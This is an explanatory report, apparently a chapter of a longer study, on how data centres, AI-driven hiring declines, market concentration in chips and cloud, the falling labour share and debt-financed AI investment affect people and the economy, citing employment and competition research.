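Data centres often harm people who do not benefit from them. Loudoun County collects large tax revenues from its data centres, while West Virginians breathe some of the pollution and electricity customers across the PJM grid share the capacity costs. Higher bills are hardest on poor households, which spend a larger share of their income on electricity. Water shortages affect people who use the same river, aquifer or public supply.

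Better rules could prevent much of this harm without reducing computing. Han and colleagues tested one approach with the 2023 electricity use of a technology company's 13 US data-centre locations. They let a scheduling program move work between sites, assuming each could use up to 1.5 times its normal energy. When the program minimised health damage, estimated health costs fell 26 per cent, from $393 million to $290 million, and electricity costs and carbon emissions also fell slightly. When it minimised carbon instead, emissions fell 7 per cent but health damage rose 3 per cent. Real sites may have less spare capacity, but the test shows that cutting carbon does not automatically protect health.

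Water use is mostly a problem of where data centres are built, since a cooling system that would strain a dry basin may do little harm in a wet one. The usual remedy for air pollution from onsite turbines is to require a permit and modern pollution controls before they run. Protecting customers from higher electricity bills is harder, because the grid operator PJM cannot quickly get the new power plants it needs. Even with a fair tariff, slower growth in data centres would help in PJM's region until supply catches up.

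Solving one local problem can worsen another. A data centre that builds its own gas plant puts less pressure on its neighbours' electricity bills, but it may pollute their air.

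## Measuring the jobs lost to AI

No country has yet seen mass unemployment from AI. The clearest sign of harm so far is that American employers have been hiring fewer young people for office work that AI can do. Lost jobs are hard to count because managers who decide not to fill a vacancy rarely record why. Researchers therefore compare employment with an estimate of what it would have been without AI, and their results depend heavily on how they make that estimate.

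### What exposure scores measure

The most widely used exposure scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers started with a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. They asked people and GPT-4 to judge whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. A task counts fully if the model could do this alone, and half if it would need extra software:

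exposure = (tasks the model speeds up alone + ½ × tasks that need extra software) ÷ all tasks

If a bookkeeper has 20 tasks, and the model could speed up six on its own and another eight only with extra software, those eight count half and the score is (6 + 4) ÷ 20, or 50 per cent.

Halving the time for half the work would free about a quarter of a bookkeeper's hours, so a firm with four bookkeepers could manage with three. It could also keep all four and take on more clients, or decide not to use the model because checking its work takes too long. The score does not mean that half of all bookkeepers will lose their jobs, and it leaves out the price of the software, the law and what customers want.

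The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, estimated in 2025 that a quarter of the world's workers have jobs that are at least partly exposed to generative AI. It also concluded that AI is more likely to change these jobs than to replace them, as Greathouse (2026) notes in *AI is breaking the career ladder. We need a career lattice*. Exposure scores are most useful for grouping occupations, so that researchers can check whether employment is doing worse in the exposed ones.

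### White-collar jobs that never appeared

Another approach is to extend a past employment trend and measure how far actual employment falls below it. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–19 trend would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. The researchers name AI as a possible cause, along with higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom.

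The size of the shortfall depends on the trend used. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, had earlier estimated a shortfall about twice as large. That estimate used the trend from 2015 to 2019, when white-collar employment grew by 1.9 per cent a year. The later estimate's trend rises more slowly because it covers a longer period that includes the 2008 financial crisis. The two estimates also seem to cover slightly different industries. The gap is about 8 per cent of expected employment in the earlier estimate and 4.5 per cent in the later one.

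The slower trend also makes over-hiring a more plausible explanation. Levanon rejects it because white-collar employment had only just returned to the 2015–19 trend by late 2022, and because the information sector, the closest to "tech", accounts for less than a tenth of the gap. White-collar employment was about 32.6 million in April 2023. If the slower trend rises by 1 per cent a year to reach the 33.4 million expected now, it stood at about 32.3 million then, so employers had some 300,000 more workers than the trend. Correcting that surplus would return employment to the trend, not take it 1.5 million below. The remaining shortfall must come from AI, from other pressures on employers, or from a trend that would have slowed anyway.

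Output data provide some evidence that AI is reducing white-collar employment. According to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), the core white-collar industries produce more than 40 per cent of US GDP with 20 per cent of the country's workers, and their output kept growing as their employment shrank. AI could explain that, but so could earlier overstaffing. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) also lists streamlined work processes and job cuts that employers made in anticipation of AI's benefits. Such expectations can eliminate jobs before AI is able to do the work.

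The 1.5 million missing jobs also do not equal the number of people left unemployed, because someone a consultancy did not hire may be working in a hospital, perhaps for less money.

### Tracking the whole economy

If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, exposed occupations should be shrinking relative to others, and more of the unemployed should come from them. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, checks national survey data for such signs. Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that this had begun before generative AI became widespread. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure had stayed largely steady since ChatGPT's release, and exposure among the jobless was not rising, according to NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse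 arrived?*

Later editions have not overturned this result. The June 2026 edition found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment. The 14 October 2026 edition found no clear link either, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

This is good evidence against claims that AI has already destroyed a large share of jobs, but weak evidence about job losses in small groups of workers. If a group makes up 5 per cent of the workforce and loses a tenth of its jobs, total employment falls by only half a per cent, which ordinary changes in the economy can easily hide.

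*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland study, found that since late 2022 unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, especially among young workers. Workers in these occupations are not leaving their jobs faster than others, but they are taking longer to find new ones. This matches the finding that the missing white-collar jobs come from weak hiring.

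Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, although this group should be among the first to suffer from weak hiring. They compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. When they also counted people who said they wanted a job but were not looking for one, the graduates' unemployment rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but they still found no significant rise. The two studies can both be right, because many graduates are not looking for work exposed to AI and some have taken jobs that need no degree, which unemployment figures do not show.

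### Payroll records of young workers

The strongest evidence of an effect comes from the records of ADP, a payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used these records to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time US employees a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared workers of the same age across the groups.

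Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. The shortfall follows from these figures:

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 19 per cent

Young people's employment in exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Like Kaymak, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap came from reduced hiring rather than more people leaving. Base pay hardly changed, though the data exclude bonuses and shares. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by 4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent in the whole sample.

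The headline figure has risen with each edition, partly because the measure changed. It was 13 per cent in the first edition, in August 2025, and 16 per cent in Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) that November. Both figures were adjusted for events that affected a whole firm, such as a lost contract. The 19 per cent figure is a simpler comparison without that adjustment. By the same measure, the gap was already 15 per cent in July 2025, so it widened by four points over the following year. The firm-adjusted estimates also changed more than the simple ones when the researchers improved how they matched job titles to occupations.

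Several other events could have hurt the same young workers at the same time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, then adjusting for other differences between occupations.

| Adjustment | Gap for workers aged 22 to 25 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
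| Share of job adverts offering remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Higher interest rates discourage hiring, and the US Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. But the occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a reply to critics, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept that rates affect overall employment but argue that they explain the fall in entry-level hiring poorly. However, their measure of sensitivity relies on rate changes before 2020 that mainly affected industries producing goods, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected offices.

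**Over-hiring.** Occupations exposed to AI did unusually well during the pandemic, so some later decline was likely. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth by mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had erased the gain by November 2022. The other 17 or so came afterwards, when a correction for over-hiring should already have ended. The results also barely change when technology firms or computer occupations, where over-hiring was most notorious, are excluded.

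From 2022, US companies could no longer deduct the full cost of research, including software development, in the year they paid it, which made programmers more expensive to employ. This change cannot explain much of the gap, because the gap persists when technology firms are excluded, and no recovery has been visible since Congress restored the deduction for domestic research in 2025.

Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation, because adjusting for it halves the gap. In another version of the sample, the adjusted gap is 5.9 points and no longer statistically significant. Students who missed months of school or university during the pandemic may have entered the job market with weaker skills. But generative AI is good at the kind of written, formal knowledge that degrees teach, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's own effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat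 the adjusted and unadjusted estimates as the ends of a range.

The gap may also be this large only among ADP's customers, who tend to be large firms. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 points in the payroll data but 2.2 in a large national survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources closely match for professional, information and financial services and differ most for education, health and public administration. It would therefore be wrong to apply the 19 per cent figure to all young Americans in exposed jobs.

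The best evidence that AI is at least part of the cause is that the declines vary with how people use it. Anthropic publishes data that separates conversations in which people hand a task to its Claude models from those in which they work on it with the model. Young people's employment fell in occupations where handing over tasks was common, but it did not fall in the same way where working with the model was common, and experienced workers' employment there tended to grow. Interest rates, education and remote work would not obviously produce that pattern.

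### Danish records of who uses AI

Exposure scores only indicate who could use AI. For the first edition of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark about their use of AI chatbots. The workers came from 7,000 workplaces and 11 exposed occupations, and the researchers linked their answers to government records of pay and hours. They then compared how outcomes changed for workers who adopted chatbots with how they changed for similar workers who did not, a method called difference-in-differences. They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out effects larger than 1 per cent.

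*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), the newest edition, reaches the same conclusion about pay and hours, but finds that most employers in exposed occupations have now introduced chatbots and that many workers have new tasks related to AI. An updated summary of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* links adoption to people changing occupations and rules out effects on earnings and hours larger than 2 per cent after two years. The result also holds for heavy users and for early-career jobs.

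The Danish study offers stronger evidence about cause than the ADP study because it measures actual use and covers whole workplaces from official records. However, comparing adopters with non-adopters misses any harm that affects both. If a law firm uses AI to win clients from a slower rival, the rival may be the one that stops hiring. The study's two-year window also mostly captures chatbots that answer questions, not agents that complete whole tasks. Its results make it unlikely that chatbots alone put many people out of work in those first years.

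### Call centres and the Philippines

Call centres should be among the first places where AI replaces workers, since much of the job consists of answering routine questions. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reported in October 2026 that worldwide employment was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. It had fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after 62 quarters without a year-on-year fall. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment tracked other office work until ChatGPT's release, but has since stalled or declined while other office work has kept growing.

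Only 10.8 per cent of the people who change jobs move up to technical support, customer success, or software and data roles, where median pay is 7 to 13 per cent higher. Half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

The Philippines is the main counter-example. Its contact centres and business-process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a rise of 3.7 per cent to 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). This growth is consistent with call-centre job losses elsewhere, because the Philippine total covers more than call centres and work can move between countries. An American company that needs fewer agents might close an office in Ohio and hire a smaller number in Manila. Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, quotes the economist Torsten Slok, who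 thinks AI is fuelling the industry's expansion.

Growth in the Philippines does not rule out job losses from AI, because hiring might have been faster without it. The industry has cut its 2028 employment target from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million, but the original target would have required growth of almost 10 per cent a year and was probably too ambitious. Proposed American laws against moving call centres abroad may also be discouraging investment.

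### Why automation can reduce or increase employment

AI affects the demand for workers in at least three ways. It reduces demand through displacement, when machines do tasks that people did. It can increase demand by lowering prices, because customers buy more of what has become cheaper. It also increases demand by creating new tasks for people to do.

The first two effects fit a short formula:

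workers needed = amount of work demanded ÷ work per employee

The Straits Times cites a study in which AI assistance raised the number of customer problems support staff solved per hour by 15 per cent. If the number of problems stays the same, the company needs 13 per cent fewer staff (1 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.87). Employment holds steady only if demand also rises by 15 per cent. Even if wages were the company's only cost and it passed on the whole saving, its price would fall by 13 per cent, so demand would have to rise by slightly more than the price fell. This rebound in demand, which would protect jobs, is the same effect that raises AI's electricity use.

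Demand responds more strongly to lower prices for some products than for others, and the response can change over time. The economist James Bessen found that machines automated 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of weavers grew because cloth became so cheap that people bought far more of it. Once people had enough clothes, further automation cut textile jobs. Software might still be at the early stage, since many small businesses would like custom programs they cannot afford. Payroll processing probably isn't, because a company with 50 employees needs 50 payslips a month however cheap they become.

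New tasks have mattered more in the long run. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who developed much of the modern theory, describe a race between automation, which removes tasks from workers, and the creation of new tasks that people do better than machines. David Autor and colleagues (2024) found in *New Frontiers* that about six in ten American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. That history is encouraging for employment in general but less so for particular workers, because the new jobs appeared over 78 years and often went to younger people in other places. The theory also assumes that people will do the new tasks better than machines, which becomes less certain as AI learns new work faster.

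### Modest estimates and rapid ones

Acemoglu, who won a Nobel prize in economics in 2024, expects AI's effect over ten years to be small. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) multiplies the share of economic activity that AI affects by the average cost it saves there. About 20 per cent of tasks, weighted by value, are exposed, and companies would find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of those within a decade:

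0.199 × 0.23 ≈ 4.6 per cent of tasks

4.6 per cent × 14.4 per cent average saving ≈ 0.66 per cent

Productivity would therefore be 0.66 per cent higher after ten years than without AI. This figure measures output, not employment, but the share of tasks AI takes over also limits how many jobs it can displace. If that share is at most 4.6 per cent in a decade, it averages less than half a per cent a year, which a labour market can usually absorb.

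Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and push unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent. In the United States, that would mean roughly 17 to 34 million people out of work. The America First Policy Institute's *AI and the Labor Market* argues that such predictions have failed so far and that any net effect on employment is probably positive. The institute is an advocacy group with close ties to the Trump administration, but national data support its claim that the predictions have failed so far. Amodei's forecast runs until 2030, however, so it is too early to call it wrong.

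The consultancy McKinsey's estimate falls between the two. In *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million American workers in declining occupations (range 6 to 16 million) may need to change jobs over the next decade. They think the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces, but that only one in seven of these workers could move into a growing occupation with little or no retraining. More than 70 per cent of the declining employment is in the lowest-paid two-fifths of jobs, such as office support and retail. The estimate of 11 million averages 1.1 million workers a year, compared with the roughly 20 million people American employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary year. The moves would be manageable if they were spread evenly and workers could get the new jobs, but much harder if they were concentrated in a few years and the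 same towns.

Most of the disagreement is about how many tasks AI will be able to do cheaply. Acemoglu's 23 per cent comes from a study of computer vision, a different technology from the models that offices are now adopting. If companies automated 80 per cent of the exposed tasks, AI would do 16 per cent of all tasks, more than three times Acemoglu's estimate. If the exposed share also doubled, the result would be 32 per cent. Acemoglu's method can therefore yield an estimate of large disruption if its inputs change, and recent tests suggest that they are changing quickly.

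### Why past employment data may not limit future effects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can complete paid freelance projects. Mazeika and colleagues, who introduced it in October 2025, collected 240 projects in fields such as product design, animation, architecture and data analysis. Each includes the client's brief and the finished work of a human professional, who took about 29 hours on average. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the professional's.

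The best agent passed 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, while its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21 per cent.

None of the employment studies could have measured the effect of agents this capable. The ADP records end in June 2026, and the Danish results mostly reflect chatbots from the first two years after ChatGPT. Any effect on jobs would also take time to appear, because employers must buy a system, reorganise work around it and decide which departing workers not to replace. Past data can show that older AI did not destroy many jobs, but they cannot rule out larger losses from newer agents. Similarly, a 2016 forecast of data-centre demand could have been right about ordinary servers and still missed the AI boom.

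The index is better evidence of how fast AI's abilities are growing than of how many people will lose work. A score of 41 per cent doesn't mean that AI can do 41 per cent of remote jobs, because the index leaves out work that requires talking to clients or cooperating in a team, which takes up much of most people's week. A client also has to find out whether each piece of the agent's work is good. If a quick look at an animation is enough, the client can try the agent first and hire a person only when it fails, which would cut the demand for animators by about two-fifths if the number of projects stayed the same. But if checking a building design takes an architect nearly as long as drawing it, the client saves little.

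### What losing a job costs

A layoff can reduce an experienced worker's earnings for decades. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) used official records from Pennsylvania to follow people who had worked for the same employer for at least six years and left during mass layoffs in the early 1980s. More than five years later, these workers were still earning about 25 per cent less per year than similar workers who had kept their jobs. Most had found work again, but for lower pay.

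Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, extended the comparison to the whole United States and 20 years. They studied men who had at least three years with their employer and lost their jobs in mass layoffs at larger firms. With later losses discounted at 5 per cent a year, these men lost an average of 1.4 years of their previous earnings if national unemployment was below 6 per cent at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 per cent. Someone who earned $60,000 would lose $84,000 or $168,000. If AI displaced 100,000 such workers, they would lose about $8 billion in a strong labour market and $17 billion in a weak one. The loss to society would be smaller if part of this money reached customers as lower prices or owners as profit.

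Losing a job can also harm health as well as income. In *Job Displacement and Mortality*, Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) found that death rates among long-serving men rose by 50 to 100 per cent in the year after a layoff and were still 10 to 15 per cent higher 20 years later.

These figures do not fit most of the people AI seems to have affected so far, who are young, were never hired and so have no seniority to lose. The closest evidence is about people who graduated in recessions. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012), in *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession*, found that graduating in a typical recession cut Canadian men's starting earnings by about 9 per cent. The loss halved within five years and disappeared after about ten, mostly as the men moved to better employers. Over the decade they lost around 5 per cent of their earnings, or $25,000 in total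 for a graduate who would otherwise have earned $50,000 a year. Kahn (2010) found larger and longer-lasting losses among white American men who graduated between 1979 and 1989.

Multiplying the displaced worker's $84,000 by the 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs would therefore overstate the cost several times over, even if AI were responsible for all of them. The recession studies could still understate what an excluded graduate loses. After a recession, graduates recover because the employers they wanted to work for start hiring again. If AI permanently removes the junior jobs where accountants and programmers learn their trade, many of those graduates will have no better jobs to move to.

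## Measuring concentration of markets and income

Even if everyone who loses work to AI finds another job, more of the economy's income could go to a few companies and their owners. The market for AI chips is already highly concentrated. The cloud market is moderately concentrated and has become slightly less so, while different companies keep taking the lead in AI models. Workers' share of US income reached a record low in 2025, but most of the decline came before generative AI.

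### Market shares, the concentration index and profit margins

The simplest measure of concentration is the combined market share of the largest few companies. It cannot distinguish a market that four companies split equally from one in which a single company has 97 per cent and three others have 1 per cent each. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) solves this by squaring each company's share before adding them up, so that large companies count for more. The Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four companies with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent:

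30² + 30² + 20² + 20² = 2,600

A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market with many small companies scores close to zero. US authorities generally call a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above that. If the two smaller companies in the example merged, the index would rise by 800 points to 3,400. The Department of Justice considers a rise of more than 100 points significant, so it would probably examine the merger closely.

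The index depends on how the analyst defines the market, and it does not show whether a company can overcharge. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods sold, gives some evidence of whether it can. But a high margin can also come from a temporary shortage or be a return on years of expensive research.

### Chips

Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of it. The company's gross margin was 74.8 per cent, so the goods it sold cost about $29 billion to supply. Net income was $65.3 billion, or 56 per cent of revenue.

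*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites an early-2024 estimate by the bank Wells Fargo that Nvidia had 98 per cent of the data-centre GPU market. That share alone puts the index above 9,600. The estimate leaves out custom chips such as Google's, which do much of the same work. If counting them cut Nvidia's share to 75 per cent, the index would still be at least 5,600, three times the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

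It is less certain that Nvidia can keep such margins. More than half of its data-centre revenue, $60.1 billion, came from hyperscale companies, which can afford to develop alternatives, and Google now sells systems built on its own chips. Nvidia expects its gross margin to slip to 71 or 72 per cent next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). But its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion. When memory and factory capacity are scarce, reserving this much can leave less for rivals, even if Nvidia only wants to fill its own orders.

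### Cloud services

*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy Research Group's estimates of each company's share of world spending on cloud infrastructure, which reached $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

| Company | Share in 2025 (%) | Share squared | Share in 2026 (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29 | 841 | 26 | 676 |
| Microsoft | 20 | 400 | 19 | 361 |
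| Google | 13 | 169 | 16 | 256 |
| Oracle | 3 | 9 | 4 | 16 |
| Alibaba | 4 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| These five together | 69 | 1,435 | 69 | 1,325 |

The five companies' combined share did not change, but their contribution to the index fell by about 110 points because Google gained on Amazon. The exact fall is uncertain because Synergy rounds the shares. Adding the smaller companies brings the 2026 index to roughly 1,360, which indicates a moderately concentrated market. Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, entered the top ten for the first time, with shares of 2 and 3 per cent respectively.

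National markets can be more concentrated than the world market. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of British spending on cloud infrastructure. Even at 30 per cent each, the two companies alone would bring the index to 1,800.

### Models and applications

Figures for AI models from the end of 2023 show how ownership ties can change the index. OpenAI received 39 per cent of spending on generative AI, Microsoft 30 per cent and Google 7 per cent. Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, and Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor. Treating the two as separate companies gives an index of at least 2,470, while treating them as one gives at least 4,810.

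Those shares soon became a poor guide to the competition. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking based on users' preferences. Korinek and Vipra calculated that users would prefer the top model to the second in only about 55 per cent of comparisons. But OpenAI still had many more users and much more revenue than its rivals. Because a company can lose its technical lead and keep its customers, rankings of model quality cannot replace sales figures.

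Applications are the hardest layer to measure because they do not form one market. A legal research tool competes with other legal tools and with lawyers, while a chatbot competes partly with search engines. Much AI also reaches people inside products they already use. A company that dominates search or office software can add its own assistant for hundreds of millions of users, including many who would never have chosen it. The number of AI applications on sale is therefore a poor measure of how much choice people have.

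### Why AI may become more concentrated

Training a model costs a lot, while serving one more customer costs little, so a developer with more customers has lower average costs. The computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost about $130 million, and spending on the largest models had been tripling each year. Three more years at that rate would bring the cost to about $3.8 billion. A developer with a billion users could recover this with less than $4 from each, but a rival with 50 million would need about $76 from each. The same model can also write code, plan holidays and check contracts, so its owner can spread the cost over many industries.

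Few companies can pay for the chips and power AI needs. In April 2026 the IEA expected the largest technology companies to raise their capital spending by 75 per cent, from over $400 billion in 2025 to at least $700 billion. Five of them were investing more than the world spends on oil and gas production. Plans have since grown. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter and expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the year. Researchers also tend to prefer employers with plenty of computing power, which makes it harder for smaller developers to hire them.

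Access to data can give the same companies an advantage. Developers are running short of good public text, and one study found that 79 per cent of US news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. Companies with their own stores of searches, emails and videos are less affected. Developers can generate artificial training data instead, but that takes more computing, which favours the companies with the most chips.

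Control of data may be less of a problem when companies use AI than when they train it. In *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, Gans separates the market for training data from the markets for input data and for AI predictions. For example, a hospital holds the patient records that an AI system needs to suggest a diagnosis, so it has some bargaining power over the system's developer.

Cloud companies and chipmakers also own parts of the model developers. Microsoft had put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI by late 2024, Alphabet and Amazon had invested in Anthropic, and Nvidia had invested in OpenAI. In its October 2024 funding round, OpenAI insisted that investors not invest in its rivals. A large company can also absorb a smaller one without buying it, as when Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI in 2024 and paid the company $650 million for a licence.

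Such ties give a developer money and computing power it might not get otherwise, but they also give a cloud company reason to favour its partner when chips are short. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of Korinek and Vipra's study, warns that developers will have growing incentives to combine with suppliers of chips and data and with makers of consumer products.

### Why the model market has stayed competitive

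No developer has yet gained lasting control of the model market. xAI produced one of the three best models within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all led the rankings at some point in 2024. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked an Anthropic model first and an OpenAI model second. High fixed costs keep out companies without billions to spend, but enough companies still have the money to compete.

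Prices have fallen quickly too. OpenAI cut the price of a given amount of output by 92 per cent in less than 20 months after GPT-4's release. Korinek and Vipra describe competition close to the textbook case in which rivals with near-identical products undercut each other until prices barely cover the cost of serving customers. The energy needed for each task has also kept falling, which leaves room for further price cuts.

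Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what leading developers can charge. The best of them are some months behind the best closed models, so a leading developer can charge extra only for that lead. Customers whose work does not need the newest model can switch. But open-weight models still need chips and data centres, so cheap models can shift profits to chipmakers, which would fit Nvidia's high margins.

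Low prices are weaker evidence of competition if investors are subsidizing them. By 2024, there were signs that some developers charged less than it cost to run their models. If investors' money runs out, weaker developers may close or sell to richer ones, and the survivors could then raise prices. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, expects profitability to be a "huge challenge" for many newcomers to cloud services and predicts consolidation in that market.

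### How automation lowers the labour share

Income can become more concentrated even in a perfectly competitive market. Suppose a company sells a product for $100 and pays $65 in wages and $35 for equipment and other capital, including a normal return to investors. The table compares two changes to this company. In the first, it automates some of the work and competition forces it to pass on the saving. In the second, it automates nothing but gains enough market power to raise its price.

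| Case | Price ($) | Wages ($) | Capital costs ($) | Extra profit ($) | Labour share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 65 | 35 | 0 | 65 |
| Automation with competition | 85 | 45 | 40 | 0 | 53 |
| Market power without automation | 125 | 65 | 35 | 25 | 52 |

The labour share falls by about the same amount in both cases, but customers gain $15 from automation and lose $25 from market power. A competition authority can act against the extra profit, but restoring the wages lost to automation would take other policies, such as taxes or wider ownership of shares. Even with a lower labour share, wages can still rise if total income grows fast enough.

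Acemoglu forecasts a modest overall effect from AI but expects it to widen the gap between capital and labour income. That matters for inequality because rich households own most of the capital. According to the Federal Reserve, the richest 10% of US households hold nearly 90% of the shares that households own. Nvidia paid its shareholders $28.1 billion in dividends and share buybacks in one quarter, and much of that went to wealthy people, although pension funds hold shares too.

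### Evidence on the labour share

In the third quarter of 2025, workers received 53.8 per cent of the income of US businesses outside farming, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That was the lowest share since its records began in 1947. The International Labour Organization put the world figure at 52.4 per cent in 2024, 1.6 percentage points lower than in 2004. Nearly 40 per cent of that fall came during the pandemic years.

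AI cannot have caused most of this decline, which in the United States began around 2000. Researchers have proposed trade, weaker unions and older forms of automation as causes. David Autor and colleagues found in 2020 that the US decline came largely from sales moving to "superstar" companies, which earn high profits and employ few workers for their size. AI could strengthen that trend if the most successful companies also use it best.

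The employment studies found little effect on pay, and AI may not be the reason white-collar output has grown with fewer workers. But even a one-percentage-point change in the labour share of US national income would be worth roughly $250 billion a year. The quarterly figures for the labour share often move by half a point or more for other reasons, so an effect of that size could take years to identify.

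### Debt and the risk of a financial crisis

The companies that build data centres increasingly rely on borrowed money. After paying for operations and investment, the four largest spenders had $62 billion left in the year to September 2026, 70 per cent less than a year earlier. Fitzgerald reports that Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more than they took in during the latest quarter.

The Bank of England estimates that hyperscale companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8 per cent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). It puts their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) explains that this total covers Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft,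 Meta, Oracle and SpaceX, and measures what they have promised to pay, not expected losses. Google alone reported $924 billion in future purchases and $152 billion in leases and similar obligations that have not yet begun.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026 described the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In circular financing, for example, a chipmaker might invest $10 billion in a model developer, which spends the money on renting computers from a cloud company. The cloud company then uses the money to buy the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker's sales rise by $10 billion, although no outside customer has paid for anything. If people later buy less AI than the developer expected, the developer cannot pay its rent, the cloud company stops ordering chips, and the chipmaker loses both its sales and its investment.

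The financing is opaque partly because a company can arrange a data centre without borrowing the money itself. Meta is paying for a fifth of two projects in Louisiana and Texas that will together cost $41 billion, and has agreed to lease the buildings once they are ready. Other investors must provide the remaining $33 billion. Meta's ordinary debt figures can therefore look modest even though it has committed to years of lease payments.

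This risk comes partly from competition, because companies borrow to avoid falling behind their rivals. The Bank thinks demand for capital on this scale may be raising interest rates around the world, which makes mortgages more expensive even for people who have nothing to do with AI. Higher rates would also make wind and solar farms more expensive, since most of their cost is upfront. In one week of November 2026, companies on the Nasdaq stock exchange lost more than $4 trillion in value, although prices later partly recovered. The effects on other markets were limited, and the Bank judged that Britain's financial system had been resilient. The Bank is warning about a larger shock that hits several weak points at once.

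### What competition authorities have done

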